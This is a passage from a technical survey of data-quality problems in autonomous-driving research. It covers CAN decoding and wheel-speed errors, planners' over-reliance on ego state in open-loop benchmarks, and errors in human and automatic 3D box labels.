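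Rounding does the most harm when software calculates one signal from another. Suppose a control unit sends the speed in steps of 1 kilometer per hour, or 0.28 meters per second. Rounding then changes the speed by at most 0.14 meters per second. But if software calculates acceleration from successive messages 10 milliseconds apart, each step looks like an acceleration of 28 meters per second squared, nearly three times gravity, and the calculated acceleration between steps is zero. Interpolation can hide the rounding from later users. The Zurich temperature sensor measures in whole degrees, yet the published files contain values in between.

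### Wrong decoding

Decoding a message requires a table that gives each signal's first bit, length and byte order, whether it can be negative, and the scale and offset that convert the stored integer into a physical unit. Carmakers keep these tables secret, and the tables vary by make, model and year, as Verma, Bridges and colleagues (2020) explain in *CAN-D*. A carmaker that adds automated driving to its own cars has the table, but a research group that fits sensors to a car it has bought may have to use a decoding kit or work out the signals itself.

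One way to identify a signal in the messages is to compare them with readings from a separate instrument. Colorado State University's *Interpreting the CAN data for a 2010 Toyota Camry* describes a drive with cruise control at about 50 miles per hour, a hard stop and a slow turn onto the shoulder. The reference logger recorded a speed curve with a distinctive shape, which makes the matching signal easier to find.

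Many decoding errors are easy to notice. If an engine speed of 3,000 is stored in two bytes and the software reads them in the wrong order, it gets 47,115. If it treats a signed 16-bit steering signal as unsigned, a stored value of −1 becomes 65,535, and the recorded angle jumps whenever the wheel passes through the center. Other errors give plausible numbers, such as a wrong scale, which makes every speed too high or too low by the same percentage but leaves the curve smooth.

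An error can also stay hidden until the car does something that wasn't recorded. The decoding method of Verma and colleagues treats any bit that never changes in the recording as unused. If a car sends its speed in steps of 0.01 kilometers per hour, the fourteenth bit stays at zero until the car reaches 81.92 kilometers per hour. A decoder developed on city drives below that speed would leave the bit out and read 100 kilometers per hour as 18. Even so, the method's average error on cars of ten makes was 81 percent lower than that of earlier methods, all of which ignored byte order and sign.

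The risk is greater when a fleet includes more kinds of car. Howson, Rohl and colleagues note in *CANdid* that different makers encode the same information differently. Fridman, Brown and colleagues' *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) had 29 cars, of five models from four makers. In a fleet like that, a wrong scale for one model would corrupt only that model's data, and a check on the fleet's average speed might miss it.

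### From a wheel-speed error to a misplaced truck

Software calculates wheel speed by multiplying a wheel's rotation rate by a stored value for the tire's radius. If a tire with a radius of 33 centimeters loses 6.6 millimeters of tread, its radius shrinks by 2 percent, and the calculated speed is 2 percent too high until somebody updates the stored value. Bends add a further error because the outer wheels travel farther than the car's center, by 8 percent for a car 1.6 meters wide on a curve with a radius of 10 meters.

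Widmer and colleagues handled both problems by using the motor on the bus's middle axle and setting the scale from satellite positions on perfectly straight stretches of road. They ignored tire slip because city buses accelerate gently, but slip would matter for a car braking on snow.

At 30 meters per second, a common highway speed, a 2 percent speed error is 0.6 meters per second. A detector that combines half a second of lidar sweeps uses ego-motion compensation to line them up, and with this error the oldest points are 0.3 meters out of place. A stationary truck ahead then appears to be driving away at 0.6 meters per second, because its oldest points lie 0.3 meters closer than its newest ones. Parked cars, walls and signs appear to move in the same way. This false speed is twice the average speed error of PointPillars with ten sweeps, and three times the speed at which the AsyncBEV tests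 counted an object as moving. Under the nuScenes rules, a box shifted by 0.3 meters still matches at every distance threshold, so mAP would hardly change.

Overestimating the turning rate by 1 degree per second also puts the oldest points off by half a degree, as much as a realistic calibration drift would.

Cars with good positioning equipment can avoid most of this. The satellite receiver on the Canadian car measures speed to within about 0.03 meters per second, an error that would misplace the oldest points by 1.5 centimeters. Wheel speed matters more in tunnels and between tall buildings, where the satellite signal drops out. Recorded positions can be wrong too. *nuscenes-devkit 1.2.0* (Caesar, Beijbom and colleagues, 2025) lists three Boston scenes with slightly incorrect vehicle positions. About ten Singapore scenes placed the car off the drivable surface until a new map version fixed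 the problem. Such errors also affect planners, which learn to reproduce the recorded path.

### Planning without cameras

Most planners learn by copying human drivers. Each training example pairs the inputs at one moment with the path the driver then took, and training reduces the distance between the planned and recorded paths. The car's current speed predicts most of its path over the next few seconds. A car moving at a steady 10 meters per second travels about 30 meters in three seconds, and a network can learn to predict this without using the images.

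In 2023, Zhai, Feng and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* that they had trained a small network to plan a car's path without camera or lidar input. It used only 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its planned positions were on average 0.29 meters from the recorded ones, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a much larger network that used cameras as well as data on the car's own state, and 1.03 for the camera-based UniAD.

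Even the command contained part of the answer, because it was "left" whenever the recorded car moved more than 2 meters to the left over the next three seconds. Without the command, the error was 0.35 meters, so most of the result came from the car's own motion.

VAD collided in 0.14 percent of cases and the small network in 0.19 percent, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. The collision test was also crude. It divided the ground into half-meter cells and counted about 2 percent of the human drivers' own paths as collisions, although none of the cars had hit anything. Zhai and colleagues called their small network an impractical toy and presented it as a criticism of the test.

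Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that the car was driving straight in 73.9 percent of the nuScenes data. Continuing straight at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 meters, lower than the 1.03 meters of UniAD without ego state. Adding ego state to the planner and bird's-eye-view features cut UniAD's error to 0.46 meters and VAD's from 1.25 to 0.37 meters.

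| Input to VAD | Average error of the path | Collisions | Paths crossing a curb | Detection score (NDS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| Simulated rain | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% | 45.5 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% | 45.5 |

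With blank images, VAD detected nothing, yet its planned path was only 9 centimeters worse on average, still better than that of a version with working cameras and no ego state in the planner (average error of 0.72 meters). Collisions and curb crossings, however, rose by half or more without the images. The average error barely reflects this because few moments in the recordings require the driver to react to anything.

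In these results, rain cut the detection score by more than a third, but the path was about as good as it was with blank images. A developer who tested robustness by measuring only the path might conclude that the planner copes with rain, when it was hardly using the images.

Errors in the speed signal carry over almost directly into the planned path. The path error was about 3 meters for a 50 percent speed error and 6 meters for a 100 percent error. If the relation also holds for small errors, a 2 percent error shifts the path by about 12 centimeters. That is a small effect compared with the 0.6 meters per second that the same error adds to the apparent speed of a stopped truck, but a speed reading stuck at its old value during braking would do more damage.

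Li and colleagues found that their planner learned much faster when given ego state, and that its image features then concentrated around the car instead of on the road ahead. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the reliance on ego state to the design of VAD, which mixes ego state into the bird's-eye-view features early, creating a shortcut from the speed signal to the plan. The paper proposes separating the two.

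### Closed-loop tests and newer benchmarks

The 2023 results came from open-loop testing, which compares a planned path with a recorded one. The recorded car follows the human driver's path regardless of the plan, so at every step the model receives the speed of a car that a human is driving well. In closed-loop testing, the plan moves a simulated car, so the next images and speed depend on the model's earlier plans. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses the simplest form of closed-loop testing, in which the other vehicles replay their recorded movements without reacting to the simulated car.

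NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, lies between the two. It excludes scenes that a constant-speed plan could solve. The model plans once for the next four seconds, and a simulation scores the plan on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. A small network given only ego state scores 66.4 out of 100, against 94.8 for the human driver, so it appeared that models could no longer score well from ego state alone.

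Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, showed that it had closed only part of it. They took DrivoR, a strong camera-based planner, and replaced its view of the current scene with stored image features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 meters of the same spot. These features describe the road layout and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but contain nothing about the traffic or the lights at the time of the test. The table compares this version with DrivoR using its cameras and DrivoR using ego state alone. Scores are comparable only within a row.

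| Benchmark | Ego state only | Ego state and earlier drives | Ego state and cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 72.9 | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 28.3 | 45.0 | 46.7 |
| HUGSIM, closed-loop | 29.1 | 32.2 | 36.4 |
| RealEngine, closed-loop | 55.1 | 72.3 | 88.2 |
| RealEngine, with road users added | 39.2 | 28.1 | 53.8 |
| Bench2Drive, closed-loop | 11.6 | 34.7 | 61.0 |

On NAVSIM, a planner that could not see other cars scored within three points of the same planner with cameras. Löwens and colleagues attribute this partly to information in the ego state. If the human driver is already braking for a red light when the test scene begins, the deceleration shows that the car is stopping, and the stored view of a crosswalk suggests where. The planner then stops in the right place without any image of the light. It also drives more cautiously than the camera version, and over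 only four seconds this caution avoids many collisions.

Bench2Drive removes that clue, because every route starts with the car standing still, and its successful routes last far longer than four seconds. In closed-loop testing on RealEngine, the speed after the first step comes from the planner's own driving. The camera version scored 16 points higher there, on the same kind of scenes where open-loop scores were nearly equal (86.6 with cameras, 87.1 without). Closed-loop testing does not always produce such a large gap. On HUGSIM, which runs for up to 56 seconds, the camera version led by only four points, probably because the 87 scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes on which the car seldom has to react to anyone.

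Models that combine images and language show a similar gap between the two kinds of test, though the evidence is weaker. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, removed the images from one such model. Its path error on nuScenes rose by 7.1 percent, while its safety score in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop crash simulation, fell by 14.6 percent. With its images intact, the model crashed in 77 percent of scenarios. Shuffling large blocks of the image raised the safety score by 8 percent, so the 14.6 percent fall may be partly chance.

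### Legitimate use and over-reliance

Speed is a legitimate input because a planner needs it to work out where the car can stop. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), removing ego state lowered a planner's NAVSIM score by 0.63 points, from 86.8, and increased the number of points it lost on blurred images by another 0.61. *EgoDyn-Bench* (2026) tested how well vision-based models understand the car's own motion. Every model did better with explicit motion data, but the models then made little use of the images for this task.

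A drop in score when the speed is removed therefore shows only that the planner uses the speed. A plan that changes with the speed proves little more, since a car at 15 meters per second should plan a longer path than one at 10. The test has to separate the two sources of information, either by making them disagree or by changing the scene while keeping the speed the same.

*Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested models that estimated a car's speed range from images, sometimes with the speed supplied as a hint. Correct hints improved every model's answers. With wrong hints, the models scored below random guessing, as they would if they copied the hint without checking it against the images. In a car, a badly decoded speed signal would act as a wrong hint.

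In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans, on pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle was in the lane. In 58 percent of the plans for scenes with an obstacle, the car drove into the space the obstacle occupied. The model had not missed the obstacle, since a simple classifier working on its internal image features could distinguish scenes with and without the obstacle almost perfectly, and the written reasoning often mentioned the hazard.

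The closed-loop results were worse. When Cercola and colleagues placed a stopped vehicle 40 meters ahead in 24 reconstructed real scenes, front collisions rose from about one run in four to four in five, although gentle braking would have been enough to avoid them. Removing the car's speed history changed the length of the planned path about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, though the cameras had much more influence on steering. This test is less conclusive than the matched pairs, because inputs with no history or no images are unlike anything in training and may disrupt the network in other ways.

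The network was able to brake. A correction that pushed the planned path away from the obstacle's exact position, added without retraining, cut the share of plans entering the obstacle's space from 58 to 15 percent. Ordinary recordings would not have revealed the problem. In 273 real moments with a stationary object ahead, mostly cars parked at the curb, only 2.5 percent of the planned paths touched it, because the human drivers rarely had to brake.

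Over-reliance on ego state also depends on how a planner is trained. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network in two ways on nuPlan, a large planning benchmark. In tests where other traffic reacts, the network scored 32 out of 100 when trained to copy recorded actions, and 87 when trained in a simulator with a reward for staying close to the human driver's position and speed. Ego state helped the simulator-trained network but hurts planners trained by copying, such as Diffusion Planner, which loses nearly 10 points when it receives additional ego-state inputs.

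A likely reason is that in a recording, deceleration is a clue that the human driver has noticed something. In the simulator, the car decelerates only because the network braked, so deceleration provides no such clue and the network has to learn from the scene when to brake. Canevaro and colleagues suggest a similar hypothesis. Their planner receives a map and the exact positions of other road users instead of images, so the experiment does not show that training in a simulator would also make a camera-based planner use its cameras.

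## How accurate are the labels, and what follows from their errors?

Most planners learn by copying a human driver's path, which the car records automatically. But detectors need people or software to mark where every car, cyclist and pedestrian was, and errors in these labels affect both what a network learns and the score it gets.

### How people and software make the boxes

Labelers work in a viewer that shows the lidar points in 3D alongside the camera images. They fit a box to one object's points and follow the object through the scene. The box stays the same size, but its position and heading change from frame to frame. In the Waymo Open Dataset, people drew about 12 million 3D boxes for some 113,000 objects, or roughly 100 per object (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019, *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*).

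Drawing every box by hand is slow, so the nuScenes labelers let software interpolate some boxes from others. Simple interpolation assumes a steady speed between two hand-drawn boxes. If those boxes are one second apart and the car brakes at 6 meters per second squared, the interpolated box at the half-second mark is 0.75 meters off. Fong and colleagues write that Scale AI checked the labels in several undocumented rounds. The nuScenes team then rechecked the position and heading of every box, and found several unlabeled objects by watching videos with the boxes drawn in.

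Increasingly, a model proposes the boxes and people correct them. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (Chen, Khaitan and Djuric, 2026) describes a system in which a detector runs after the drive and suggests a box for each vehicle, which labelers then adjust until it fits tightly.

Showing annotators a proposed label saves time, but people who are unsure tend to accept a suggestion. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for class names. When annotators saw a proposed class, the share who chose it rose by 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in everyday photographs and by 6 points for the street scenes of Cityscapes, but did not rise for KITTI. The experiment did not cover proposed box positions, where a small error is harder to notice than a wrong name.

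### How closely people agree

A lidar measures only the sides of an object that face it, so labelers must estimate where the far side is. *Labels Are Not Perfect* (2020) therefore proposes replacing each exact box with a probability distribution calculated from the lidar points.

To test the consistency of its labels, Waymo had 12 experienced labelers relabel five recordings three times. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) reports that their boxes overlapped by an average of 81 percent in 3D and 88 percent seen from above. Two identical boxes around a 4.5-meter car overlap by 88 percent when one is shifted 29 centimeters lengthwise. In *LATTE* (2019), which tested a labeling tool on KITTI, pairs of volunteers averaged 84.5 percent agreement, and an expert's boxes overlapped the official ones by 86 percent.

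A common rule counts a vehicle detection as correct if its 3D box overlaps the labeled box by at least 70 percent. Human relabelers, scored against Waymo's official labels as if they were a detector, reached an average precision of 86.5 at that threshold and 60.5 at 80 percent. *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) reports that an automatic labeling system called CTRL scored 90.2 and 66.3 on the same recordings.

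The comparison gives the software two advantages. *DetZero* (2023), a paper on another automatic labeling system, points out that the relabelers worked from single frames, while the official labels drew on many. CTRL had also trained on Waymo's labels and could learn their conventions. But a further test supports the result. Experienced annotators carefully relabeled 1,000 vehicles on which CTRL and the official labels disagreed, and the new boxes overlapped CTRL's more than they overlapped the official ones. The CTRL team also noticed that official boxes were occasionally at the wrong height. A benchmark with a strict overlap rule therefore measures label noise as well as detector quality, at least for hard objects.

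### Boxes fitted to points from the wrong moment

Disagreements between labelers vary from box to box, whereas timing errors push many boxes in the same direction. A dataset gives one time for all the boxes in a frame, but a spinning lidar may hit a car at any point in a 100-millisecond sweep. A car moving at 30 meters per second travels 3 meters during that sweep.

In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) suspect that labelers fitted each box to an arbitrary set of the object's points, regardless of when the lidar recorded them. In the public datasets Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, the latter recorded from trucks, they found one box that matched points captured 30 milliseconds after the stated time and one that matched points captured 35 milliseconds before it, respectively. The team,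 mostly from the truck maker Traton, found the same problem in its own recordings.

Their correction estimates six values for each object in each frame: two for its position on the ground, and its heading, speed, turning rate and acceleration. It assumes that turning rate and acceleration are constant over short periods. The distance an object moves along one axis during a time Δt is then

Δx = [s₁ω sin θ₁ + a cos θ₁ − s₀ω sin θ₀ − a cos θ₀] ÷ ω²

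where s is the speed, θ the heading, ω the turning rate and a the acceleration, with s₁ = s₀ + aΔt and θ₁ = θ₀ + ωΔt. For an object moving in a straight line, this reduces to s₀Δt + ½aΔt².

The software uses this formula to move every lidar point to where it would have been at the stated time. For a car driving at 15 meters per second, a point captured 30 milliseconds late moves back 45 centimeters. Starting from the original labels, a search then adjusts the six values in every frame to minimize

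cost = motion mismatch + 1,000 × (share of points outside the box + looseness of fit) − 0.0001 × distance from the recording vehicle

The motion mismatch is high if the object could not plausibly have moved from one box to the next. The looseness of fit is low when the points lie close to a face of the box. The last term slightly favors boxes farther from the vehicle, because lidar points fall on an object's near side and the rest of the box should extend behind them. Box sizes and heights do not change.

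The table gives the results for objects moving at 3 meters per second or more. The spread is three standard deviations of the distance between the original and corrected boxes.

| | Argoverse 2 | MAN TruckScenes | The team's own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of the objects | 11.1 m/s | 13.6 m/s | 15.6 m/s |
| Extra lidar points inside the corrected boxes | 17.5% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Spread along the direction of travel | 1.36 m | 2.54 m | 2.17 m |
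| Spread sideways | 0.55 m | 1.19 m | 0.69 m |

Some boxes were off by as much as 2.5 meters. The error grew with the object's speed but did not depend on its distance.

The number of points inside the boxes rises partly because the search maximizes it. The direction of the errors is better evidence, because it follows the timing of the scans, a pattern that careless drawing would not produce. In Argoverse 2, the points date from the stated time or up to 100 milliseconds later, and the boxes tended to be too far ahead. In the other two datasets, the lidars scan the busier side of the road before the stated time, and the boxes there tended to be too far back.

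These sizes don't apply to the datasets as a whole, because the correction takes so much computing that the team processed only ten sequences from each. For Argoverse 2, it chose the ten with the fastest traffic. A cyclist riding at 5 meters per second would be only 15 centimeters out of place after 30 milliseconds. All three datasets also use several lidars. The Waymo cameras and lidars are much better aligned, with an offset of at most 7 milliseconds in nearly all frames. Even so, Waymo shifted its boxes to match the images more closely before holding a contest for camera-only detectors, according to *LET-3D-AP* (2022).

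To test how much such errors affect a benchmark, Justo Miro and colleagues added random errors of the measured size to the Argoverse 2 test labels and rescored a published detector, VoxelNeXt. Its average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, and its average position error rose from 0.46 to 0.65 meters. The 4.5-point drop in precision is larger than the 2.3-point lead VoxelNeXt had over the previous best detector, FSD, when it was new.

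The experiment probably overstates the effect, because the team applied errors measured in the fastest sequences to the whole test set. It also doesn't show that VoxelNeXt and FSD would swap ranks, since the team did not rescore FSD. If label errors lowered both detectors' scores by 4.5 points, the ranking would stay the same.

### Missing, misplaced and misnamed objects

Other audits have looked for objects that labelers missed. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had several people search 1,497 KITTI images for pedestrians. The original labels contained 896 pedestrians. Outside the regions that KITTI marks as "don't care", where its labelers deliberately left objects unlabeled, the team found another 228 pedestrians with no box and 156 with a badly placed one. If we count only pedestrians on whom the annotators largely agreed, the original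 labels still had missing or inaccurate boxes for at least 18 percent.

The 2026 audit covered all of KITTI's labeled images and three other datasets. Annotators took three rounds to mark every object they could see and drew a box around each one. At least 11 people then voted on each object's class. A box counts as missing if the original labels have almost nothing in that place, and as misaligned if an original box overlaps it by 10 to 50 percent. Percentages in the table are relative to the number of original labels. "Clear" objects are at least 40 pixels tall and have a class probability of at least 80 percent, based on the votes.

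| Dataset | Objects counted | Missing | Misaligned | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | All | 22,710 (57.4%) | 7,167 (18.1%) | 1,026 (2.6%) |
| KITTI | Clear | 961 (2.4%) | 2,174 (5.5%) | 479 (1.2%) |
| Cityscapes | All | 5,249 (8.4%) | 2,385 (3.8%) | 85 (0.1%) |
| Cityscapes | Clear | 2,229 (3.6%) | 1,318 (2.1%) | 56 (0.1%) |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | All | 16,219 (44.1%) | 7,736 (21.0%) | 254 (0.7%) |
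| COCO | Clear | 2,685 (7.3%) | 3,497 (9.5%) | 98 (0.3%) |
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | All | 3,654 (11.6%) | 2,210 (7.0%) | 52 (0.2%) |
| Pascal VOC | Clear | 761 (2.4%) | 1,290 (4.1%) | 25 (0.1%) |

The count of 22,710 missing objects in KITTI overstates its labeling errors, because about 16,000 of the objects lie in "don't care" regions and were left out deliberately. Only 397 are both clear and outside those regions, equal to 1 percent of the original labels.

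Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing boxes are the main kind of label error. This holds when small and doubtful objects are counted, but among clear objects, misaligned boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. Misaligned boxes may be undercounted in Cityscapes because annotators added new boxes to the training images without changing the existing ones.

The new labels have errors too. Reviewers estimated that the new labels miss 11.6 percent of the visible objects in KITTI, compared with 41.5 percent for the original labels. The new annotators also left out 849 boxes that were in the original labels, and a review found that 594 of these marked real objects.

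These audits cover 2D boxes in images, and there is less evidence about 3D lidar boxes. *LMD* (2023) used software to compare the output of two detectors with KITTI's 3D labels and list the 100 most suspicious places for each detector. Reviewers confirmed label errors in 92 places on one list and 97 on the other. On nuScenes, they confirmed 13 of 49 suspected errors for cars. These results don't show how common label errors are, because the software picks the most suspicious cases.

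### Wrong vehicle sizes

A labeled box can be in the right place but have the wrong size. Chen and colleagues at the self-driving company Aurora gave photographs of vehicles to commercial vision-language models and asked for the make, model, generation and factory dimensions. The most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified the make, model and generation for 98 percent of a sample of vehicles. The team then compared the factory dimensions with human labels for 3,821 vehicles in Aurora's data and 1,931 in Waymo's.

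| Average difference from the human label | Aurora | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.26 m | 0.27 m |
| Width | 0.08 m | 0.25 m |
| Height | 0.08 m | 0.14 m |

Waymo's boxes were nearly always wider and taller than the vehicles' factory dimensions, apparently because some include mirrors and antennas. The label for one Toyota Prius was 0.4 meters wider than the car's body. The label for a Ford pickup was 2.72 meters tall, 0.92 meters more than expected, seemingly because of its antenna. A detection that matched the pickup's body exactly would overlap that label by at most 66 percent, so a rule requiring 70 percent overlap would count it as false.

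Including the mirrors can be reasonable, since an autonomous vehicle has to avoid hitting them. But Aurora's labels leave out small mirrors, so a network trained on both datasets would get conflicting labels for the same car.

Hidden parts of objects cause the opposite error. In Aurora's data, the lidar had reached only the rear half of a partly hidden SUV, and the labeler's box was 0.62 meters too short. A planner using such a box would treat the space occupied by the front of the SUV as free road. Chen and colleagues found only a few such cases, by checking the largest disagreements, so they give no overall rate.

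### Objects that only one sensor can see

Because labelers work mainly from lidar points, the labels also depend on what lidar can detect. nuScenes requires each box to contain at least one lidar or radar point, which penalizes camera-only detectors both for missing objects that no camera could see and for finding objects that only a camera could see. If a distant black car returns no laser or radar signal but is visible in the image, finding it counts as a false detection for a camera-only detector. *Once Detected, Never Lost* describes the same convention at Waymo. Its detector, CTRL, can infer a hidden object's position from earlier and later frames, but to match the official labels, the team deleted boxes that contained no points.

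Waymo's separate camera labels give an idea of how many visible objects the lidar labels miss. Labelers drew 2D boxes around everything visible in the images, whether or not the lidar had reached it. They drew 9.0 million vehicle boxes, compared with 6.1 million in the lidar data, even though the five cameras don't cover the rear. Part of the difference comes from vehicles that appear in two cameras at once, and part from the lidar labels ending at 75 meters. Even so, many vehicles visible in the images have no 3D box.

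The convention also affects training. An unlabeled car counts as background, so training penalizes a detector that fuses camera and lidar for reporting a car that only the camera can see. The detector could learn to ignore the camera where the lidar returns no points. This follows from how training works, but none of these datasets' papers measures how strong the effect is.

### When label errors change the ranking

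Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on both the original and the new labels, using average precision out of 100. The first three in the table were trained on each dataset's original labels. The other three are general-purpose detectors that look for objects by name and were not trained on those datasets.

| Detector | KITTI, original | KITTI, new | Cityscapes, original | Cityscapes, new |
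|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| YOLOv8-World | 19.9 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 9.3 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 13.8 |

The team describes the rankings as largely stable, which is fair for COCO and Pascal VOC, where only adjacent detectors swapped places. But on KITTI, Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first, and the three detectors trained on KITTI lost more than half their scores.

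Those three had learned the habits of KITTI's labelers, including which objects they skip and how they draw boxes. The original test labels reflect the same habits, so detectors that reproduce them score higher. Grounding DINO had not learned these habits, so many of the objects it found counted as false detections until the new labels included them. An error shared by the training and test labels can therefore favor one kind of detector over another. Random errors in the test labels lower every score but are less likely to change the ranking, unless two detectors have very close scores.

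Because of scan-timing errors in Argoverse 2, a detector that has learned where the labelers put their boxes could likewise score higher than one that places each car correctly.

### Which errors cancel out in training

Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error over many examples. If the network predicts a position and training minimizes the squared error, its best answer for a group of similar-looking inputs is the average of their labels. Each label can be written as

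label = true position + systematic error + random error

Random errors largely cancel out when averaged. If they have a standard deviation of 0.45 meters, the average over 100 similar examples is typically off by 4.5 centimeters, and over 10,000 examples by less than half a centimeter. The systematic error is the same in every label, so adding more data does not reduce it.

The same applies to missing labels. If labelers overlook one pedestrian in four at random, the best a network can do is report similar pedestrians with about 75 percent confidence, which is usually enough for the detection to count. If they skip nearly all pedestrians beyond a certain distance, the network learns not to report pedestrians there.

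In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), networks learned to recognize handwritten digits with more than 90 percent accuracy even when the labels were right only slightly more often than chance. The wrong labels were spread across the digits, so their effects roughly canceled out. The networks needed more examples as the labels got noisier.

Object detectors tolerate random errors less well. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) damaged KITTI's 2D training labels in several ways and measured average precision for cars. Training on undamaged labels gave an average precision of 0.629, according to *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (2020), which reprints the results.

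| Damage to the training labels | 25% probability | 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes shifted and resized at random | 0.577 | 0.502 |
| Several kinds of error combined | 0.457 | 0.317 |

KITTI has only 7,481 labeled training images, so label errors have few examples over which to average out. Detectors also use the labels to decide which parts of an image show an object, so a shifted box marks some background as car and some of the car as background. These errors don't average out as well as errors in a single number.

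Dataset size isn't the whole explanation, because label errors caused a similar loss on the much larger COCO dataset. In *Narrowing the Gap* (2022), random errors in the training boxes cut one detector's average precision from 38.9 to 33.6. A correction method that combined each noisy box with a second network's predictions raised the score to 35.6. Newer designs may be less sensitive. *Universal Noise Annotation* (2023) found that most advances in detection had also made detectors more tolerant of label errors, especially in transformer-based designs.

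Correction methods of this kind usually assume that many of the labels are accurate. *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection* (2025) points out that this assumption fails when boxes drawn on one camera's images are reused for a second camera whose images are slightly shifted relative to the first's, because every label for the second camera is then wrong.

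The scan-timing errors are closer to this case than to random noise. A network can easily learn them because the points that misled the labeler are also in its input. It can fit the box to those points without accounting for when the lidar captured them. On the road, it would then place each moving car where the beam hit it rather than where it was at the stated time. Justo Miro and colleagues suggest giving each box its own timestamp, which would make the label match the points without requiring the network to estimate motion. They expect errors in the training labels to reduce performance on the road by amounts similar to those in their benchmark test, but this is a guess because they haven't retrained a detector on corrected boxes.

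### Training on automatic labels

These questions matter in practice for automatic labeling, because software makes its mistakes consistently. *DetZero* reports one of the clearest experiments. The team trained its labeling system on a tenth of Waymo's human-labeled training sequences, used it to label the rest, and then trained the same lidar detector on different mixtures of human and automatic labels. The table gives the detector's average precision for each mixture.

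| Training labels | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| All human | 75.4 | 77.5 |
| 10% human, nothing else | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| 90% automatic | 74.1 | 78.6 |
| 10% human and 90% automatic | 74.4 | 78.9 |

When trained on automatic labels, the detector did nearly as well on vehicles as with human labels, and slightly better on pedestrians. The automatic labels contained fewer pedestrians, leaving out hard cases such as distant people, and the team suggests that a detector trained on them reports fewer false pedestrians. That raises average precision, but the same training may make the detector more likely to miss real pedestrians far away.

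*Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) found a similar problem in 2D detection, where the labeler settings with the highest precision, measured against human labels, produced the worst detectors. A likely reason is that a labeler set to report only high-confidence detections leaves out small and partly hidden objects, and the network learns to leave them out too. Automatic labels for four datasets cost $1.18 and took a little over an hour, against an estimated $124,000 and 6,700 hours for human labels. Detectors trained on the automatic labels scored about 0.38 on average, compared with 0.44 for those trained on human labels.

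Sometimes labels are missing for a whole class. MS3D++, a labeling system that merges the output of several detectors, discards cyclists in its refinement stage. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) needed a modified version that keeps them, because cyclists were the rarest and most vulnerable class in its data.

Size errors are also systematic. *OpenBox* (2025) describes a labeling system that uses one standard size per class when it can't determine the full extent of a pedestrian or cyclist, so its boxes are often too large or too small. In *AmodalBox* (2026), boxes fitted only to the visible lidar points of nuScenes objects tended to be the wrong size, and adding an estimate of each object's complete shape raised mAP by 21 points. The system also combines the lidar points of stationary objects across frames. When the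 researchers made it treat 40 percent of moving objects as stationary, it smeared their lidar points and mAP fell by 3.5. Treating stationary objects as moving lowered mAP by only 1.0.

One remedy is to give doubtful labels less weight in training. *VSRD++* (2025) does this by assigning each automatically generated box a confidence based on how well it matches a 2D box in the image. Moving, hidden and cut-off objects get the lowest confidence. This limits the damage from bad boxes, but the network also learns least about the positions of the objects that are hardest to locate.

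Having people correct the labels works only if they do it carefully. In the 2025 KITTI audit, the fastest method asked 11 people one question about each box, "Is it a pedestrian?", and took 38 seconds of labor per box, but it introduced several hundred new errors. Splitting the question in two, and asking more people when the answers conflicted, took 78 seconds per box and introduced far fewer errors. Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality relabeling added more errors than it removed.

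## What do discarded, repeated and overlapping recordings do to a model and its test scores?

A team that finds a bad recording can repair it, relabel it or delete it. Deleting it takes the least effort but changes what the remaining data represent. If the team then trains and tests a model on the cleaned data, the score measures only how the model drives with sensors that always work. Repeated recordings also distort results, most of all when test drives follow the same streets as training drives.

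### Deleting the scenes with faults

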